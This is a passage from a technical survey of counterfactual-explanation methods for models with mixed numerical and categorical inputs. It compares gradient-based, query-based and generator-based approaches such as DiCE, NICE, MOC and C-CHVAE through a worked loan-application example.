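| Rented | 1 | −0.2 | 0.992 |
| Owned | 0 | 0.3 | 0.012 |
| Free of charge | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score rises to about 0.385. The second step adds only about 2,200 to income, mainly because the score is now closer to the target.

An income of 34,000 and a loan of 46 months are ordinary values, but the housing columns now contain (0.992, 0.012, 0), which does not describe any type of housing.

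### How rounding can undo a counterfactual

Picking the category with the largest entry after the search finishes gives a valid category, but it can undo the change the search found. Suppose the applicant can change neither income nor duration, and the search keeps the housing entries between 0 and 1 with a sum of 1. It stops at (0.6, 0.4, 0), the nearest such point with a score of 0.50. Rounding turns this into (1, 0, 0), which is the original application, with a score of 0.30. The method therefore finds no counterfactual, although owning a home would have scored 0.80.

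*Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees* (2021) reports experiments on trees whose splits test weighted sums of features. When the search ignored the one-hot constraint and rounded afterwards, the rounded input sometimes missed the target class and in other cases was a poor approximation of the best solution.

*GLOBE-CE* (2023) shows that when a method adds fixed amounts to one-hot columns and then picks the largest entry, each category either stays the same or changes to the one category that received the largest addition. A renter becomes an owner only if the owned column gains more than 1 relative to the rented column. In the example that ended at (0.6, 0.4, 0), the relative gain was 0.8, so rounding restored the original category. The first step in the table produced a relative gain of 0.02. A method that rounds after every step would erase gains this small each time,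 so housing would never change.

Wachter and colleagues ran a separate search for each category of race. This avoids rounding and guarantees real categories, but with several categorical features, each combination of categories needs its own search. The loan application has three types of housing and two types of job, so it needs six searches. Fifteen categorical features with two categories each would need 32,768.

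### Why trees give no useful gradient

Like a random forest, a decision tree has a gradient of zero almost everywhere because it only compares features with thresholds. Raising income from 30,000 to 30,100 never changes the prediction unless a threshold lies between the two.

Boosted trees add up the outputs of many trees. The sum has more jumps than a single tree's output, and usually smaller ones, but it is still flat between them. The "gradient" in gradient boosting is the slope of the training error with respect to the model's predictions, which the training algorithm uses to fit the next tree. It does not measure how the score would change with a higher income.

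When the slope is zero, the score term drops out of the update and leaves only the distance term, so a search that starts at the factual stays there and one that starts elsewhere moves back toward it. For objectives without usable gradients, *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (2019) recommends gradient-free search and notes that evolutionary algorithms can easily handle categories. Of the fixes below, only prototype-guided search can work without a differentiable model.

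### Freezing or flipping the categories

The simplest fix is to change only the numerical inputs. *TABCF* (Panagiotou, Heurich and colleagues, 2024) describes Wachter and colleagues' method as working this way in its benchmark, with all categories held at their original values. An implementation can do this by setting the gradients for the one-hot columns to zero. The categories are always valid because they are the applicant's own, but the search can never find B. In the COMPAS bail data, such a method could change only the number of prior offences.

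*Explaining Deep Learning Models with Constrained Adversarial Examples* (2019) presents CADEX, which lets the one-hot columns move away from 0 and 1 during the search. If the second-largest entry then exceeds a threshold, CADEX sets it to 1 and the others to 0, because the largest entry usually belongs to the original category and the second-largest to the category that the gradient steps raised most. With a threshold of 0.3, (0.6, 0.4, 0) becomes "owned" instead of "rented", and in the loan example the result is valid. Flipping guarantees a real category, but the new category can still change the prediction in an unwanted way. The threshold also acts as an implicit penalty on categorical changes, since lowering it makes them more frequent.

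Numbers can need rounding too. *DECE* (2020), which describes an interactive tool for exploring counterfactuals, gives the example of a patient's number of pregnancies, which must be an integer. The tool first replaces each value with a meaningful one. If the counterfactual is no longer valid, the tool changes the feature with the largest normalised gradient by at least one unit, and repeats this until it gets the desired prediction or reaches a maximum number of steps. The adjustment is often small for a count or an income, but it has no direct equivalent for housing, where the smallest possible change is a whole category.

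### DiCE

The original DiCE method searches for k counterfactuals at once by minimising

(1/k) Σ yloss(f(c_i), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(c_i, x) − λ₂ · det(K)

where c₁ to c_k are the counterfactuals, yloss penalises a wrong prediction, and det(K) measures how diverse the set is. Mothilal and colleagues start from random inputs, set λ₁ to 0.5 and λ₂ to 1, and run gradient descent for at most 5,000 steps. The method needs a differentiable model, and the paper assumes a classifier with two classes.

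For an applicant who wants approval, the loss is the hinge loss max(0, 1 − logit(f(c))), where the logit is the model's output before its conversion to a probability. The loss is about 1.85 at a probability of 0.30, 1 at 0.50, and zero from about 0.73 upwards. It therefore pushes the search somewhat beyond the approval threshold but not towards a probability of 1, which would require larger changes. The extra margin may also partly offset any drop in probability caused by rounding.

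For categories, DiCE adds a high penalty when the one-hot columns of a feature do not sum to 1. This penalizes results such as (0.9, 0.8, 0) but not (0.6, 0.4, 0), which sums to 1 without being close to a single category. In its last step, DiCE picks the largest entry of each feature, which guarantees a real category but does not guarantee that the rounded input is still valid.

The matrix K contains 1/(1 + dist(c_i, c_j)) for each pair of counterfactuals. For two counterfactuals at distance d, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + d)². It is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 at a distance of 1, and about 0.94 at a distance of 3, so the reward for moving them further apart shrinks as the distance grows. The determinant term also affects categories. In the census and LendingClub data, the methods without it returned counterfactuals whose categorical features hardly differed.

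After the search, DiCE restores numerical features to their original values one by one, as long as the prediction stays the same. It considers only small changes, below a threshold that is at most the feature's MAD. This pass can remove changes that rounding has made unnecessary. For example, if the search ends with 0.55 in the owned column and a small income rise, rounding to "owned" may raise the score enough that the income rise is no longer needed, and the pass removes it. But the pass never restores a categorical feature, so an unnecessary change of housing would remain.

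Panagiotou and colleagues found that DiCE rarely changed categories. On the Adult census dataset, 94% of the features it changed were numerical, although a feature importance analysis showed that education and occupation also influenced the model. They attribute this to CARLA, a library for comparing counterfactual methods, whose DiCE implementation rounds after every step. They followed one feature with seven categories through the search. Each time the gradient began to favour a new category, the sum-to-one penalty rose and rounding restored the old one.

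This is good evidence against rounding at every step, but weaker evidence against DiCE as first published, which rounds only at the end. The examples in the original paper include changed categories. For a 22-year-old high-school graduate in the private sector, one counterfactual was a self-employed 34-year-old with a doctorate. Random starting points probably help, because the search doesn't have to move away from the original category first.

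The DiCE library's query-only modes propose whole categories, so they have no fractional entries to round. A result labelled "DiCE" can come from very different searches, and the findings above concern only the gradient-based search.

*GradCFA* (Sanderson, Mao and Woo, 2025) keeps much of this design for neural networks, but extends the search to models with more than two classes and adds a term for plausibility. For categories, it uses the squared difference between 1 and the sum of the one-hot columns, which is again zero for (0.6, 0.4, 0). The published algorithm has no rounding step, so as written it encourages one-hot categories but doesn't guarantee them. If the search gets stuck at a poor solution, GradCFA adds random noise to the features that have already changed and starts again. This helps it escape local minima, but noise on a one-hot column can move the entries further from any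 category. The loss also includes a count of changed features, which can't guide the individual steps because its slope is zero almost everywhere, for the same reason as a decision tree's.

### Searching in a learned space

Another approach takes the small steps in the latent representation of a variational autoencoder (VAE) rather than in the input. A VAE consists of two neural networks. The encoder turns a record into a short list of numbers, the latent representation, and the decoder turns such a list back into a record. Small changes to the list can alter several features together, in ways that resemble the training data.

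Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, use this idea in REVISE. They encode the factual as z₀ and then take gradient steps on z to minimise

ℓ(f(G(z)), 1) + λ c(x, G(z))

where G is the decoder, ℓ is the loss for missing the desired class, and c is the distance between the factual and the decoded record. The search stops when the model gives the decoded record the desired class. The gradient has to pass through both the model and the decoder, so both must be differentiable.

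A decoder encourages realistic combinations of features but does not guarantee valid values. For one client in data on credit card defaults, REVISE changed the number of months with high spending from 6 to 0.0547 for a linear model and to 1.9147 for a neural network. For the neural network, it also returned a maximum bill over six months of about 1,549 but a most recent bill of about 2,060, a contradiction that Joshi and colleagues point out. Categorical values can be invalid too. If the decoder outputs probabilities such as (0.6, 0.4, 0), the method still has to round them. Duong and colleagues list difficulty with categorical features as a weakness of VAE-based methods that rely on gradient descent.

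TABCF also searches in the latent space of a VAE but changes how the decoder produces categories. It uses the Gumbel-softmax function, which turns the decoder's probabilities p into

y_i = exp((log p_i + g_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log p_j + g_j)/τ)

where each g is random noise from the Gumbel distribution and the temperature τ controls how close the result is to a single category. TABCF picks the largest y and passes a strict one-hot vector to the model, but computes the gradient from the soft values. With probabilities of (0.6, 0.4, 0), the decoder produces "rented" in 60% of draws and "owned" in 40%. The search therefore tries out owning a home long before it becomes the most probable category.

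TABCF gives the model only one-hot records, with exactly one category per feature, so no later rounding can change the prediction. The gradient is only approximate, however, because it comes from the soft values rather than the record the model scored, and a search can still end without a valid counterfactual. On Adult, TABCF changed numerical and categorical features about equally often. Its counterfactuals were not sparse in a later comparison by Panagiotou and Ntoutsi, where it changed 46% of categorical features on average.

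### Guiding the search with noise removal

Zhang, Barr and Paisley (2025), in *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, combine the Gumbel-softmax function with a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into realistic records through a series of small corrections. Their method adds noise to the factual and then removes it in steps, each time using the classifier's gradient to shift the result towards the desired class. For a categorical feature, the method adds a multiple of this gradient to the logarithms of the category probabilities. If owning a home raises the score, "owned" becomes a little more probable at every step.

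Without soft values, guiding the search would require scoring every combination of categories, and the number of combinations multiplies in the same way that makes separate searches impractical. Soft values avoid this, but the choice of temperature involves a trade-off. Ignoring the noise, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 stay the same at a temperature of 1 and become about 0.98 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.1. A low temperature brings the values close to a real category, but the gradients can then vanish or vary widely between random draws. Zhang and colleagues derive an upper bound of 1/(16τ²) on the variance, so halving the temperature τ quadruples the bound. They start with a higher temperature and lower it gradually.

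At the end, the method picks the category with the largest soft value, which guarantees a real category. It encourages validity but doesn't guarantee it, because the gradients come from the soft values and the final choice can still change the prediction. The distance term applies only to numerical features. For categories, Zhang and colleagues aim to match the distribution in the target class, so their method has no explicit penalty for changing a category such as housing. They report good results on four datasets, but each has only one to three categorical features, so they are a weak test of how the method handles categories. They call the method model-agnostic, although it requires a differentiable classifier.

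### Following prototypes instead of the model

Van Looveren and Klaise's method converts the number for each categorical feature back to the nearest category before each call to the model. The model therefore scores only real categories, and the method returns a counterfactual only if the model assigns the converted record a different class.

When the model's gradients are unavailable, the method can estimate them by changing one feature at a time:

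∂f/∂x_k ≈ ( f(x + ε_k) − f(x − ε_k) ) / 2ε

Here ε_k changes feature k by a small amount ε and leaves the others unchanged. The estimate takes two calls to the model per feature at every step, which is 8 calls for the four features of the loan application and 1,568 for a small image of 28 by 28 pixels.

Estimating gradients numerically removes the need for access to them, but the estimate is zero wherever the model's output is flat. A decision tree, for example, usually returns the same score for two nearby inputs. Categories cause the same problem. If free housing is encoded as 0.83 and renting as 1, a change of 0.01 from renting converts back to renting, so the estimated slope is zero.

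The prototypes give the search a direction without using the model's gradient. Van Looveren and Klaise first have the model label a sample of training records. They then represent the nearest other class by a prototype, which is either the average encoding of several nearby records or, without an encoder, a single nearby record. A term in the objective penalises the squared distance to this prototype, and computing that term's gradient requires no calls to the model. The search can then drop the prediction loss and call the model once per step, to check whether the class has changed. In this form, prototype-guided search works with any classifier, including trees, as long as training data are available.

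Replacing the prediction loss with a prototype term can greatly reduce the number of model calls. On a breast cancer dataset with 30 numerical features, the search took 2,752 steps on average with the prediction loss and 182 when a prototype term replaced it. If the first version had to estimate its gradients numerically, it would need about 165,000 calls, compared with 182 for the second. But this dataset has no categorical features. For categories, Van Looveren and Klaise illustrate the method on the Adult dataset without comparable measurements, so the experiments are better evidence for its speed than for its handling of mixed inputs.

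### Changing the model instead of the search

In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) train the model itself so that ordinary gradient searches return more plausible counterfactuals. During training, they repeatedly generate counterfactuals and penalise the model for favouring them over real records from the target class. They also use unfinished counterfactuals as adversarial examples, which the model must learn to classify correctly. The procedure requires a differentiable model and adds no rule for categories, so any guarantee about categories must come from the search.

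On three other real tabular datasets, the training reduced the average distance between counterfactuals and real records of the target class by about 10%. On Adult, the reduction was 0.19%, with a standard error of 1.05 percentage points, so there was no detectable improvement. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest this may be because Adult has a large share of categorical features, which makes valid counterfactuals hard to generate during training and leaves the model with fewer examples to learn from.

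The explanation fits the way gradient searches stall on one-hot columns, but the experiment does not rule out other causes. A second plausibility measure, which compares the distribution of counterfactuals with that of real records, did improve by 34% on Adult. The share of valid counterfactuals for the trained model fell from 0.99 to 0.68 on Adult, but it also fell from 1.00 to 0.72 on the credit card default data, where both plausibility measures improved. Training on Adult with and without its categorical features would test the explanation more directly.

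## How do model-agnostic methods search by querying the model?

A method that can only query the model can change a categorical input from "rented" to "owned" in one step, but it has no gradient, so it needs another way to choose which inputs to try. WhatIf and NICE take values from past records, while MOC generates candidates at random and keeps the best.

The loan application shows how they differ. Suppose the model scores inputs as in the gradient example: each extra 1,000 of income adds 0.01, each month off the loan adds 0.02, and owning a home instead of renting adds 0.50. The bank approves scores of 0.50 or more, and its data include three similar customers:

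| | Income | Duration (months) | Housing | Job | Prediction | Distance from factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 30,000 | 48 | rented | temporary | refuse | 0 |
| Record 1 | 36,000 | 45 | rented | temporary | refuse | 0.12 |
| Record 2 | 34,000 | 44 | owned | temporary | approve | 1.12 |
| Record 3 | 45,000 | 40 | rented | permanent | approve | 1.31 |

The distance is the sum of range-scaled differences and category mismatches, which is four times Gower's distance because there are four features.

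### WhatIf: return the nearest suitable record

WhatIf runs the model on every stored record, discards the records without the desired prediction, and returns the nearest one left. Record 1 is closest to the applicant, but the model predicts a refusal for it, so WhatIf returns record 2. The explanation is that the applicant would have received the loan with an income of 34,000, a 44-month term and a home of their own.

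This combination of values belongs to a real customer, so it is certainly possible. But it includes more changes than necessary, because owning a home would have been enough (change B). The number of unnecessary changes tends to grow with the number of features, since a past customer is unlikely to match the applicant on most of them. Returning an actual record also shows one customer another's data, which a bank may not be allowed to do.

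Dandl and colleagues extended the original method to return several of the nearest records and to accept any desired range of predictions, so it also works for regression models.

### NICE: copy only part of the record

NICE also begins with a nearby record, but usually copies only some of its values. Brughmans and colleagues designed it for classifiers with two classes. It works as follows:

1. Find the nearest record that has the desired class and that the model classified correctly.
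2. List the features in which this record differs from the factual.
3. For each listed feature, create a candidate by copying that single value into the current input, and calculate a reward for the candidate.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest reward. If it has the desired class, return it. Otherwise, remove the copied feature from the list and repeat step 3 with this candidate as the current input.

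The user chooses one of three rewards. Let x₀ be the factual, x_prev the current input, x the new candidate, f the score for the desired class and d the distance:

sparsity: f(x) − f(x_prev)

proximity: [f(x) − f(x_prev)] / [d(x₀, x) − d(x₀, x_prev)]

plausibility: [f(x) − f(x_prev)] · [e(x_prev) − e(x)]

The sparsity reward is the gain in score from one more change, and the proximity reward is the gain per unit of added distance. In the plausibility reward, e is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress records and rebuild them. The error tends to be larger for records unlike its training data.

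In the example, NICE starts from record 2, assuming the model classified it correctly. Record 2 differs from the factual in three features, so the first round has three candidates:

| Value copied from record 2 | Score | Gain in score | Added distance | Gain per unit of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of 34,000 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| Duration of 44 months | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.0 |
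| Owned housing | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.5 |

With the sparsity reward, NICE chooses owned housing because it raises the score the most. The new score is 0.80, so NICE stops and returns B after testing three candidates.

With the proximity reward, income and duration tie for first place, and NICE keeps whichever it tested first. Suppose that is income. The score is still only 0.34, so NICE adds the shorter duration in the second round, which raises the score to 0.42. Only housing is left for the third round, so NICE returns the whole of record 2, at a distance of 1.12, although B is closer, at 1.00.

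The version meant to minimise distance has returned the more distant counterfactual. NICE is a greedy algorithm, so it takes the best step available in each round and never undoes one. The small changes to income and duration looked efficient, but they could not reach the threshold and became unnecessary once housing changed. Such cases seem to be uncommon in practice. Brughmans and colleagues found that the sparsity and proximity rewards often lead to the same counterfactual, and that their proximity results did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

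The plausibility reward could also delay the change of housing. If few homeowners have a temporary job and an income of 30,000, copying "owned" first would raise the reconstruction error and make the reward negative. However, the formula wrongly gives a positive reward to a change that both lowers the score and raises the error, because the product of two negative numbers is positive.

NICE can always find a counterfactual if the data contain at least one correctly classified record with the desired class, because in the worst case it copies every differing value and returns that record. But NICE can only combine values from the factual and one record. It could never find change A, a rise in income to 50,000, because record 2 has an income of 34,000.

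The choice of record also affects which categories can change. Because a category mismatch adds so much to the distance, NICE tends to choose records with the same categories as the factual. Suppose the bank had also approved a renter with a temporary job, an income of 60,000 and a 30-month loan. Its distance would be 0.66, so NICE would start from that record instead of record 2 and could not propose a change of housing.

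Brughmans and colleagues tested NICE on 40 datasets, 16 of which had both numerical and categorical features. They trained a neural network and a random forest on each dataset and explained 200 predictions per model. NICE found a counterfactual for every prediction. SEDC, a similar method that copies each feature's average or most common value instead of a neighbour's value, succeeded for 78% of the neural networks' predictions and 72% of the random forests'. SEDC can always reach the class that the model assigns to a record made entirely of these average or most common values, but it may fail to reach the other class.

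The study also tested whether counterfactuals found for a neural network worked on a random forest trained on the same data. The random forest gave the new class to 94% of counterfactuals that were complete neighbouring records, but to only 68% of those found with the sparsity reward, which copied only a few values. A short counterfactual may therefore be easier to follow but more likely to fail if the bank replaces its model.

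### MOC: keep every useful trade-off

Dandl, Molnar and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Objective Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced MOC, which doesn't combine the desired properties into a single number. It tries to minimise four objectives separately:

- the distance between the prediction and the desired range, which is zero inside the range
- Gower's distance to the factual
- the number of changed features
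- Gower's distance to the nearest training record, as a measure of plausibility

As *CountARFactuals* (2024) points out, Wachter and colleagues' definition does not explicitly require sparse or plausible changes. The last two objectives add these requirements.

MOC compares candidates by Pareto dominance. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The next table lists A, B and C with two new candidates, D and E. D raises income to 55,000, and E shortens the loan to 38 months. Every candidate in the table is valid, so the first objective is zero for each.

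| Candidate | Distance to factual | Features changed | Distance to nearest record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: income 50,000 | 0.0500 | 1 | 0.0500 |
| B: owned housing | 0.2500 | 1 | 0.0300 |
| C: income 35,000, 40 months | 0.0525 | 2 | 0.0275 |
| D: income 55,000 | 0.0625 | 1 | 0.0625 |
| E: 38 months | 0.0500 | 1 | 0.0500 |
| Record 2 | 0.2800 | 3 | 0 |

A and E both dominate D because they change the same number of features as D and are closer to both the factual and the data. Among the five candidates other than D, none dominates another. C, for example, is more plausible than A but changes one more feature. If these were the only candidates, MOC would return all except D.

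B is in this set only because the data contain record 2. Without that record, B's distance to the nearest record would be 0.28, and A would dominate B. MOC's results therefore depend partly on which customers are in the data.

Dandl, Molnar and colleagues argue against fixing weights in advance because the objectives are hard to balance before anyone has seen the options. In the table, the best option depends on the weights. C has the lowest sum of the two distances, at 0.080, compared with 0.100 for A. If the distance to the nearest record counts only a tenth as much, A has the lowest value, at 0.0550, compared with 0.0553 for C. MOC returns both, so the applicant can choose between them, whereas minimizing a weighted sum would return only one, without showing how close the other was.

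### How MOC generates candidates

MOC adapts NSGA-II, a standard genetic algorithm for problems with several objectives. It repeatedly combines, alters and selects candidates. The R package works with 20 candidates at a time by default.

To create the first 20 candidates, MOC draws random feature values from the observed ranges and then returns some features to their original values. It is more likely to leave a feature changed if it strongly affects the prediction. To measure this effect, MOC varies one feature while holding the others fixed and calculates how much the predictions spread.

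In each generation, MOC combines pairs of candidates to produce new ones. For numbers, it generates values around those of the two parents. For categories, it takes the value of one parent or the other. It then mutates some of the features:

- For a number, it adds a random amount drawn from a normal distribution. An income of 35,000 might become 37,200.
- For a feature with several categories, it picks one of the permitted categories at random, with equal probability.
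- For a feature with two values, it switches to the other value.

If a number falls outside its permitted range, MOC moves it to the nearest limit. Users can set these limits and keep features such as country of birth fixed.

After mutation, MOC resets some features to their values in the factual. This matters most for numerical features, because random mutations would almost never return an income to exactly 30,000. Without resets, nearly every candidate would change nearly every numerical feature. The package resets each feature with probability 0.4 by default, so a candidate that differs from the factual in four features keeps all four differences only about 13% of the time.

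MOC then chooses 20 candidates from the 20 old and 20 new ones. It first takes the candidates that no other candidate dominates, then the non-dominated candidates among the rest, and so on until it has 20. If a group is too large for the remaining places, MOC prefers the candidates that differ most from the others in the group. Standard NSGA-II measures this difference only by objective values, so it would treat A and E as duplicates. MOC also compares their features, so it can keep both the higher income and the shorter loan.

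Random mutation can produce unlikely combinations, such as an 18-year-old with a doctorate. Dandl, Molnar and colleagues propose instead to draw each new value from a distribution that depends on the candidate's other features. This improved the results in their experiments, but it is off by default in the package because it makes the search considerably slower.

On ten datasets, every version of MOC did better in each generation than a random search with the same number of candidates, and the advantage was clearest on datasets with many features.

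### What MOC returns

MOC can return inputs that don't have the desired prediction. For example, raising the applicant's income by only 1,000 gives a score of 0.31, which the bank would refuse, but the change is so small that no valid counterfactual dominates it. MOC can penalise such candidates during selection, but some may remain in the results, so the user has to filter them out.

Dandl, Molnar and colleagues give an example from German credit data. A 22-year-old woman asked for a loan of 5,951 over 48 months, and a support vector machine gave her a probability of 0.41 of being a good risk. MOC returned 136 candidates, of which 82 reached the target of at least 0.50. All 82 shortened the loan, and 86% changed the amount borrowed. These options were therefore less varied than their number suggests, but their agreement is also evidence that the loan's duration mattered to the model. The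 paper leaves open how users should choose from such a set.

Another example from the paper shows the limits of MOC's plausibility measure. A logistic regression gave a patient a 0.89 probability of having diabetes. One of MOC's counterfactuals lowered her plasma glucose from 120 to about 3, far below any healthy level, yet its distance to the nearest training record was only 0.05. Gower's distance averages over all eight features in these data, so a difference of 40% of one feature's range adds only 0.05. A single absurd value can therefore have little effect on the measure, especially in data with many features.

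### Comparing the three methods

Dandl and colleagues compared WhatIf, NICE and MOC on six datasets. On each dataset, they trained a random forest, boosted trees, a support vector machine, a logistic regression and a neural network. They then explained ten predictions from each trained model, 300 in total. To make the methods comparable, they had WhatIf return ten records. They ran NICE with all three rewards, let it continue until its candidate matched the neighbouring record, and collected every valid candidate along the way.

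| | WhatIf | NICE | MOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity | worst | middle | best |
| Sparsity | worst | middle | best |
| Plausibility | real records by design | better than MOC | worse than NICE |
| Runtime | fastest | about twice MOC's with 100 features | faster than NICE with 100 features |

MOC also had the best hypervolume, closely followed by NICE. Hypervolume is a combined measure of the objectives that grows as a set of counterfactuals covers more good trade-offs between them.

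In their 2023 preprint, Dandl and colleagues reported that NICE took 17 times as long as MOC when there were many features. They changed this to twice as long in the version published in December 2025, but the earlier figure is still in circulation. Both figures are for the extended form of NICE, which runs three times and doesn't stop at the first valid counterfactual. When the data had few records, NICE was faster than MOC on average.

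The benchmark also favours MOC in that it measures proximity, sparsity and plausibility with the same formulas that MOC minimises. NICE's plausibility reward uses the error of an autoencoder instead, so NICE was partly optimising something the benchmark did not measure.

The evidence for mixed features is limited because only one of the six datasets, the German credit data, contains both types, with 7 numerical and 13 categorical features. Four of the others are entirely numerical and one is entirely categorical. MOC returned the most non-dominated counterfactuals on four of the six datasets, but not on the credit data. The overall ranking is therefore weak evidence of which method would work best for a loan applicant.

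### Other genetic searches

Several methods keep the genetic search but change its objectives or how it ranks candidates. Duong and colleagues also adapt NSGA-II, with objectives that include causal relations between features. They measure diversity only by objective values, so their search is less likely than MOC to keep both A and E.

*A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) replaces Pareto dominance with a lexicographic approach, which ranks the objectives by priority. The simplest such search compares candidates on the most important objective and uses the next only to break ties. In the loan example, if sparsity came first and proximity second, A and E would tie for first place, and C would lose to B despite being much closer to the factual. An order of priority is easier to choose than numerical weights, but it must still be chosen before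 the user sees the options.

*CARE* (Rasouli and Yu, 2021) uses NSGA-III, a successor to NSGA-II, for both classifiers and regressors. It starts with much the same validity, proximity and sparsity objectives as MOC, and users can add modules for plausibility, consistency between features, and personal constraints. The plausibility module checks a candidate only against correctly predicted records with the same outcome, whereas MOC accepts any training record as a neighbour.

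In one example from census data, the model predicted an income of at most $50,000 for a divorced 35-year-old woman who worked in sales. With the basic objectives alone, CARE proposed a capital gain of 7,688. With the plausibility module, it proposed longer hours, a managerial job and marriage, but changed her relationship status to "husband" and left her sex as female. The consistency module removed this contradiction by changing her sex as well. CARE produced advice she could in principle follow only with the last module, which let the user hold features such as sex fixed. The added modules also raise the counterfactual's cost, since they rule out simpler changes.

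### Models that predict from examples in the prompt

Query-based search has a newer use with models that predict by in-context learning. The user gives such a model a handful of past records with their outcomes, followed by a new record, and the model predicts the new record's outcome without further training. The prediction depends on which past records the user chooses, so the same applicant could receive a different decision, and a different counterfactual, if those records changed.

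Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data*, studied counterfactuals for these models. Queries can be expensive here, and their method, ASR-ICL, assumes that each one reveals only whether the input gets the desired class. It minimises

L(x, x′) = [0 if x′ gets the desired class, otherwise 1] + λ c(x, x′)

where the cost c is the sum of the scaled numerical changes plus 1 for each changed category.

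To save queries, ASR-ICL searches only a few features at a time. It picks a small group at random, looks for the lowest loss it can reach by changing only those features, and updates a score for each feature in the group:

I_j ← 0.5 I_j − 0.5 L_min/k

where k is the size of the group and L_min the lowest loss found. All scores start at zero, and the probability of choosing a feature is proportional to exp(I_j). The search within each group uses an existing algorithm that handles both numbers and categories.

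For example, suppose ASR-ICL tries one feature at a time with λ = 0.1. Changing income alone can win approval at a cost of 0.20, so its lowest loss is 0.02 and its score becomes −0.01. A permanent job alone would not win approval, so the best option for job is to change nothing, which gives a loss of 1 and a score of −0.50. ASR-ICL is then about 1.6 times as likely to choose income as job. This ratio can grow with more trials, but it never exceeds about 2.7 if each small search finds its optimum, because changing nothing already limits the loss to 1. The method therefore continues to explore features that have not helped so far.

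Dong and colleagues tested two models designed for tables, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, and five general language models, including GPT-4o from 2024. ASR-ICL needed a third to a half as many queries as a search over all features at once, and it found lower-cost counterfactuals. With 32 examples in the prompt, it found valid counterfactuals for 71% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and which of three two-class datasets was used. For TabPFN-2.5, the rate was 100% on all three datasets.

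With only four or eight examples, the share of valid counterfactuals was unstable and varied widely between models. Validity improved and the average cost fell with more examples. When the researchers repeated the search with new sets of 32 examples, the average validity and cost changed little. This is reassuring about overall performance, but individual applicants could still receive different advice, since single counterfactuals can change while the averages stay the same.

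Results were weaker with more than two classes. On student-performance data, ASR-ICL found valid counterfactuals in every case for the two table models, but in only 42% to 55% of cases for the four smaller language models and 84% for GPT-4o.

The study also reports lower costs for ASR-ICL than for DiCE. On Australian credit data, ASR-ICL with TabPFN-2.5 had an average cost of 3.83, compared with 8.96 for DiCE. But DiCE explained a separately trained neural network, so the difference may come from the models as much as from the search. A method for linear models had an even lower average cost of 1.76, but it found valid counterfactuals in only 82% of cases.

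### The price of query access

The number of queries varies greatly between methods. WhatIf needs one prediction per stored record, and a bank can reuse these predictions for every applicant until it changes the model. NICE needs the same stored predictions and then tests at most d(d + 1)/2 candidates, where d is the number of features in which the factual and its neighbour differ. This limit is 6 candidates for the three differences in the loan example and 5,050 for 100 differences. By default, MOC uses 20 candidates and 175 generations, or about 3,500 queries, regardless of the number of features. A complete run of NICE therefore needs more queries than MOC only when at least 84 features differ, which helps explain why NICE was slower on the widest data in the benchmark.

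The time per query matters as much as the number of queries. In Brughmans and colleagues' experiments, NICE with the sparsity reward took an average of 15 milliseconds to explain a neural network's prediction and 573 milliseconds to explain a random forest's, because the forests took much longer to make each prediction. Both are fast enough for a loan application. A search with thousands of queries would be far less practical if each query were a paid request to a large language model.

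WhatIf, NICE and MOC also depend on past records, so an outside auditor who cannot see the bank's data could not use them as designed. ASR-ICL's objective doesn't require past records, but it has no term for plausibility.

None of these methods is guaranteed to find the counterfactual with the lowest cost. In the loan example, A has a distance of 0.20, while WhatIf returns a counterfactual at 1.12 and NICE returns one at 1.00 or 1.12, depending on the reward. MOC could find A, but its search is random, and it stops after a set number of generations or when the results no longer improve. Neither stopping rule shows that no lower-cost counterfactual exists. For example, a decision tree might approve the applicant at an income of 30,500, but a method that never tested an income between 30,500 and 34,000 would miss this.

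## What is gained by training a generator of counterfactuals in advance?

MOC makes about 3,500 queries for one applicant and then starts from scratch for the next, so a bank explaining 1,000 refusals needs about 3.5 million queries. An amortised method instead trains a generator once, usually on past records and the model's predictions for them. The generator then produces a counterfactual for each new applicant with little or no further search.

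A generator trained in advance can produce counterfactuals much faster than methods that run a gradient search for every person. *DiCoFlex* (Furman, Marszalek and colleagues, 2025) compares how long several methods took for 100 people. After training, its generator took 0.12 seconds, while DiCE, REVISE and TABCF, which all run gradient searches, each took more than 1,000 seconds on average. Some other searches are much faster. Brughmans and colleagues measured 15 milliseconds per explanation for NICE on neural networks, so 1,000 people would take 15 seconds. FlowCF, one of the fastest generators, takes up to 35 seconds to train and produce 1,000 explanations. The two figures come from different hardware, but they suggest that speed alone is a weak reason to prefer a generator to NICE.

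Generators have other advantages. They can learn which values occur together, and some of them produce counterfactuals without any access to the model.

### C-CHVAE: a widening search in a latent space

*Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020) introduces C-CHVAE, which trains a variational autoencoder, as REVISE does, but searches its latent space without gradients. C-CHVAE keeps protected features fixed and varies only the free ones. Its decoder uses a suitable probability distribution for each free feature, such as a log-normal distribution for income (which rules out negative values), a Poisson distribution for the number of past loans, and category probabilities for housing.

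The search has four steps:

1. Encode the applicant as a point z in the latent space.
2. Draw random points from a thin shell around z, decode each into a record, and submit the records to the model.
3. If no record gets a different label, move the shell outward and repeat step 2.
4. Otherwise, return the record whose latent point is nearest to z.

The search works like Growing Spheres, except that the spheres grow in the latent space, where most points decode to realistic records. It stops without a result if it leaves the range of latent values found in the training data.

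The cost function is the distance between latent points, ‖z − z′‖. Pawelczyk and colleagues see this as an advantage because nobody has to decide how far apart two occupations are. But the trained network still implicitly sets an exchange rate between numbers and categories, as Duong and colleagues' encoder does. An autoencoder with different settings might reverse the cost ranking of changes A and B.

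There is little evidence that the method works well with categorical inputs. It models the features of one of its two real credit datasets as amounts and counts, and it is demonstrated with categories on an artificial dataset with two features.

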